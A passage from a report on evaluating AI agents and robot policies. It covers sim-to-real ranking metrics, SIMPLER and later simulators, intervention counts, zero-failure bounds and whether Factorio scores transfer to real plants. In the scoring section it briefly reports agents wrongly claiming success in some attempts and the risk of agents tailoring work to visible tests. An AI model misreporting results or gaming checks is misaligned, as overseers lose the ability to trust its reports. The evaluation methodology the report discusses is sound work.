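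The test conditions also have to match. Li, Luo and colleagues describe a robot policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then failed all 8 trials from the same starting positions after people had reorganised the laboratory. A gap between simulated and real performance measured before the reorganisation would no longer have applied.

A paired test also needs a simulator that computes the task's outcome. The sputtering machine's emulator, for example, computed no film thickness to compare with that of the real mirrors.

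### Whether the simulator picks the right winner

Developers often only want to know which of several agents is best. A simulator can be useful for this even if all its scores are too high, as long as it ranks the agents in the same order as tests on the real machine. There are two common ways to measure how well the two rankings agree.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line:

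r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²),

where Sᵢ and Rᵢ are agent i's simulated and real scores, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

Roboticists already used this correlation when Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. If the simulator puts two agents in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores. If the order is right, the violation is zero. For each agent, one takes the largest violation that involves it, then averages over all agents:

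MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of agents and vᵢⱼ the violation between agents i and j. Lower is better.

Here is an invented example with three agents:

| Agent | Simulated score | Real score | Gap | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

The simulated scores differ from their average by 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and the real ones by 0, 0.2 and −0.2. The products of these paired differences add up to 0.04, and the denominator is 0.08, so r = 0.5. The simulator misorders only one pair: it ranks A above B, although B's real score is 0.2 higher. The rank violation is therefore (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. A developer who trusted this simulator would choose A and get an agent that works 40% of the time instead of 60%.

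Suppose the real scores had been 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The correlation would be 1 and the rank violation 0, yet every agent would score 30 points lower on the machine than in simulation. A plant therefore can't judge from a good ranking alone whether even the best agent is good enough to use.

When all the agents perform about equally well, small random differences can change the correlation a lot. The rank violation stays small when agents with similar real scores are ranked in the wrong order, which is usually right, but it can hide a large error in the simulator. In the cup example from *YUBI-Real2Sim*, the simulator scored the worse policy 36 points higher, but the violation was only 0.05 because the real scores differed by 5 points.

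### SIMPLER and its successors

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two common robot set-ups, to test policies trained on real robots. They aimed to make the simulation just realistic enough to rank the policies correctly. They adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements of the real one, put photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects, and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

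On three types of task with one of the robots, SIMPLER's simulated results for six policies had an average correlation of 0.924 with real results and a rank violation of 0.056. A common shortcut, which checks how closely a policy's actions match recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308.

Partial visual matching could make the ranking worse. On tasks with a drawer, the rank violation was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.142 when the team matched the background and the drawer but not the robot, and 0.050 when they matched all three. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent appearance confused the policies. They also stress that they do not aim to replace real tests.

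A later comparison was less favourable to SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ran five vision-language-action models on a real robot arm 1,115 times and compared the results with those from three simulators. The tests varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and, except in SIMPLER, the objects.

| Simulator | Average correlation | Average rank violation |
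|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The choice of policies may explain part of SIMPLER's drop. Three of the six policies in the 2024 test were the same model at different stages of training, including a barely trained version that any reasonable simulator could distinguish from the finished one. The 2026 study compared five recent models, which are harder to tell apart, and used a different robot.

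Its measurements were also noisy. Each model had only five real runs per task and type of change, or at most 45 for each type of change. By a rough calculation, two models would have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be clear. With only five models, unrelated scores would have a correlation above 0.8 about one time in 20. The study shows that a simulator can't be assumed to work for new robots and policies, but it is weak evidence for the exact ranking of the three simulators.

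It also checked whether policies failed for the same reasons in simulation and on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout. Only REALM reproduced this pattern. A developer who used VLA-Arena would have concluded that layout was the main problem and might have tried to fix the wrong weakness.

Other successors report better agreement, on very different amounts of evidence:

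- *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its ranking on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both places and one failed in both.
- *PolaRiS* (2025) paired six real scenes with simulated copies and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene. It reports a strong correlation, and it supports cameras on the robot's wrist, which SIMPLER does not.
- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real attempts. Its evidence for opening and closing things is thinner.
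- *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics equations with a neural network that generates video of what the robot would see. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot tests.

*DREAM* ranked three policies correctly on both of two tasks, despite its gaps. Random ordering would rank three policies correctly one time in six, so the two results are encouraging but not conclusive. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task to get a steadier figure. But pooling can make a simulator look better than it is, because a task that is easy for every method, both in simulation and on real machines, raises the correlation even if the simulator can't rank the methods within that task.

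A single unusual policy can have the same effect. *AnyRank* (2026) also used RoboArena, with a different video-generating simulator, and found a high correlation across seven policies. That correlation depended on one policy, and the simulator ranked the other six poorly. *RoboWorld*'s result is harder to dismiss this way, because its rank correlation, which ignores the distances between scores, was also nearly perfect.

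### Counting interventions and decisions

Success rates don't show how much help an agent received, so a third measurement counts how often people stepped in and lists the decisions the agent made itself. According to Li, Luo and colleagues, AutoEval, a system in which robots test policies around the clock, completed about 850 runs in 24 hours with three human interventions. That rate, about one intervention per 280 runs, would help a plant manager decide how many people to keep on call.

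The number of manual takeovers means little without a list of the decisions the agent makes. A thermostat can run for years without intervention because it only switches a heater on and off. The agent in Yokkaichi needed no manual takeover in 35 days, but it controlled only two valves. An agent that ran the whole plant with one takeover a week could be far more capable.

A low intervention count can also result from a manager's patience. Operators at Yokkaichi called to ask whether they could stop the agent, and a less patient manager might have recorded several interventions with the same agent. Testers should therefore decide beforehand what will make them step in, and record the reason each time.

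Researchers need to count each kind of human help separately. Li, Luo and colleagues point out that resetting equipment, labelling results, correcting mistakes and watching for danger are different jobs, and that automating one can leave the others to people. For example, when a robot solved a Rubik's Cube with programs written by agents, a person still gave the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene.

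Approval is especially hard to count. If a person approves 100 scripts and changes none, the scripts may be excellent, or the person may have stopped reading them. Evaluators can test this by adding a few deliberately faulty scripts to a practice session and seeing how many the reviewer catches.

### How much a clean record proves

As with the robot fitting seals, an agent that has never failed may just not have had enough chances. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

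(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. It is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures. *Interactive World Simulator* uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for its error bars.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Two successes, such as the two Mars drives that Claude planned, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, though this doesn't mean that such a high rate is likely. For more than about 20 runs without a failure, 3/n is a good approximation of this upper limit, where n is the number of runs.

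An agent that fails once needs 93 runs instead of 59 to show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. Testers can't avoid the extra runs by discarding the failed run and starting again, because an agent with enough fresh starts will eventually, by luck, complete 59 runs without a failure.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. Fifty-nine batches made on one day with one lot of raw material might all succeed for the same reason, and batches made with the next lot could all fail. Ten thousand simulator runs without a failure tightly bound the failure rate in that simulator, but they provide no evidence about faults that the simulator leaves out.

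### Who keeps score

All these measurements depend on judging correctly whether a run succeeded, and the agent itself is a poor judge. *CodeActionBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues) hides its scoring program from the agent and compares the result with what the agent claims. The best system's claim was correct in 68 of 75 attempts. That is good, but an operator who relied on its claims would have been misled or left without an answer in the other seven.

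Using a second AI model to judge success is not necessarily reliable either. In another benchmark, the best of 13 image-reading models had an accuracy of 77% at judging whether a robot had succeeded, averaged over successes and failures. If a judge were right 77% of the time in both cases, an agent that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 28% of the time, and one that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 72% of the time. The difference between them would shrink from 80 points to 43.

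Hidden scoring also keeps an agent from tailoring its work to the test. *EdgeBench* runs its scoring program in a separate container that the agent can't read. Weaker agents in that benchmark more often relied too much on their own local checks, so their work could look better to them than it was.

Evaluators' expectations can bias their scores, so some robotics teams mix the runs of competing policies in random order and don't tell the evaluator which policy is running. This matters most when success is subjective, such as whether a towel is folded neatly. Instrument measurements, such as an X-ray measurement of a mirror, leave much less room for bias.

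Researchers should set the success threshold before the first run, as the sputtering team did, because afterward they may be tempted to choose one that the agent happens to meet. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for industrial agents, bases the threshold on how much authority the agent has, because mistakes do more harm when nobody can undo them. An agent that drafts a maintenance order could pass with a success rate too low for one that opens a valve.

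Testers should also fix the number of runs in advance, unless their statistical method allows early stopping. A tester who checks after every run and stops when one agent is ahead will often pick a winner by chance. In one of the robot tests in *AnyRank*, even 50 real runs per policy were not enough to tell two policies apart.

A human baseline shows whether a task is hard or the test is unfair. It should include enough people, with the same tools, information and time as the agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison that included only one player at each experience level and paused the game whenever a model was processing. Real machines don't pause, and *GameWorld* (2026) notes that in a real-time game, a two-second delay can be enough for a character to fall off a platform.

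### What a score in Factorio predicts

No published study appears to have correlated scores in Factorio or a similar game with performance on industrial equipment. The claim that Factorio skills carry over to real factories therefore rests on how similar the tasks look. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), for example, calls the game an ideal testbed because its limits on resources, energy and transport resemble real engineering problems.

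The closest evidence is from a different game and tests a different skill, prediction. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 language models predicted events in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, and compared their scores with three leaderboards for forecasting real events. The correlations were between 0.79 and 0.95, but each comparison covered only four to six models. Pooling the comparisons gave a correlation of 0.73, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

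So game scores can predict performance outside the game, at least when the skill is the same. But the skill in both cases was forecasting, and none of the models operated anything. General ability could also explain much of the relationship, since stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. The game scores correlated at 0.76 with a general index of model ability, about as high as the pooled correlation for forecasting.

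In *EdgeBench*, five models finished in the same order on games as on scientific tasks. All of those tasks took place on a computer, so the result doesn't show whether the order would hold on real machines. A factory game is worth running as a predictor only if it provides information that a general index doesn't.

Games can still be useful as early indicators. Hopkins and colleagues ran the Factorio server at an average of 218 operations a second on a laptop, and the same starting conditions can be repeated exactly. Because the game's score is open-ended, it can still distinguish between strong models that have solved every task in an ordinary benchmark. A team can use the game to find out within a day that a new model repeats failed commands or loses track of its plan, and fix that before booking time on a real machine. For this purpose, the game only has to expose faults that would also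 matter on the real machine, not predict the success rate there.

The argument against using games as evidence is that they can hide the faults that matter most. In Embodied First Exam, a set of simulated robot tasks described by Li, Luo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's exact state and reset it at will. It solved 30% of the same tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and normally no resets. Agents in Factorio can also read every machine's exact state, so a high score in the game could fall just as much in a plant with imperfect sensors.

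The software around the model, called the harness, can also change the score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. On another set of the robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% with OpenAI's Codex and 22% with Anthropic's Claude Code. A low score in Factorio may therefore reflect a poor harness, so developers could be wrong to reject a model for that score.

Another weakness of public games is that models may have read guides and solutions during training, and developers can tune their models to a popular test. *OpenGameEval* (2026) points to a growing literature on such contamination and on benchmarks that don't measure the skill they are supposed to.

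A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give ten models the same harness and score them both in Factorio and on a small physical production line with a hidden judge, then check whether Factorio predicted the ranking on the physical line better than a general index did. Scoring the line in stages, as *PLCBench* did, would show whether models failed at reading the equipment, changing it or keeping it under control. Ten models are few enough to be practical, but unrelated scores would still correlate above 0.55 about one time in 20, so only a strong correlation would be convincing.
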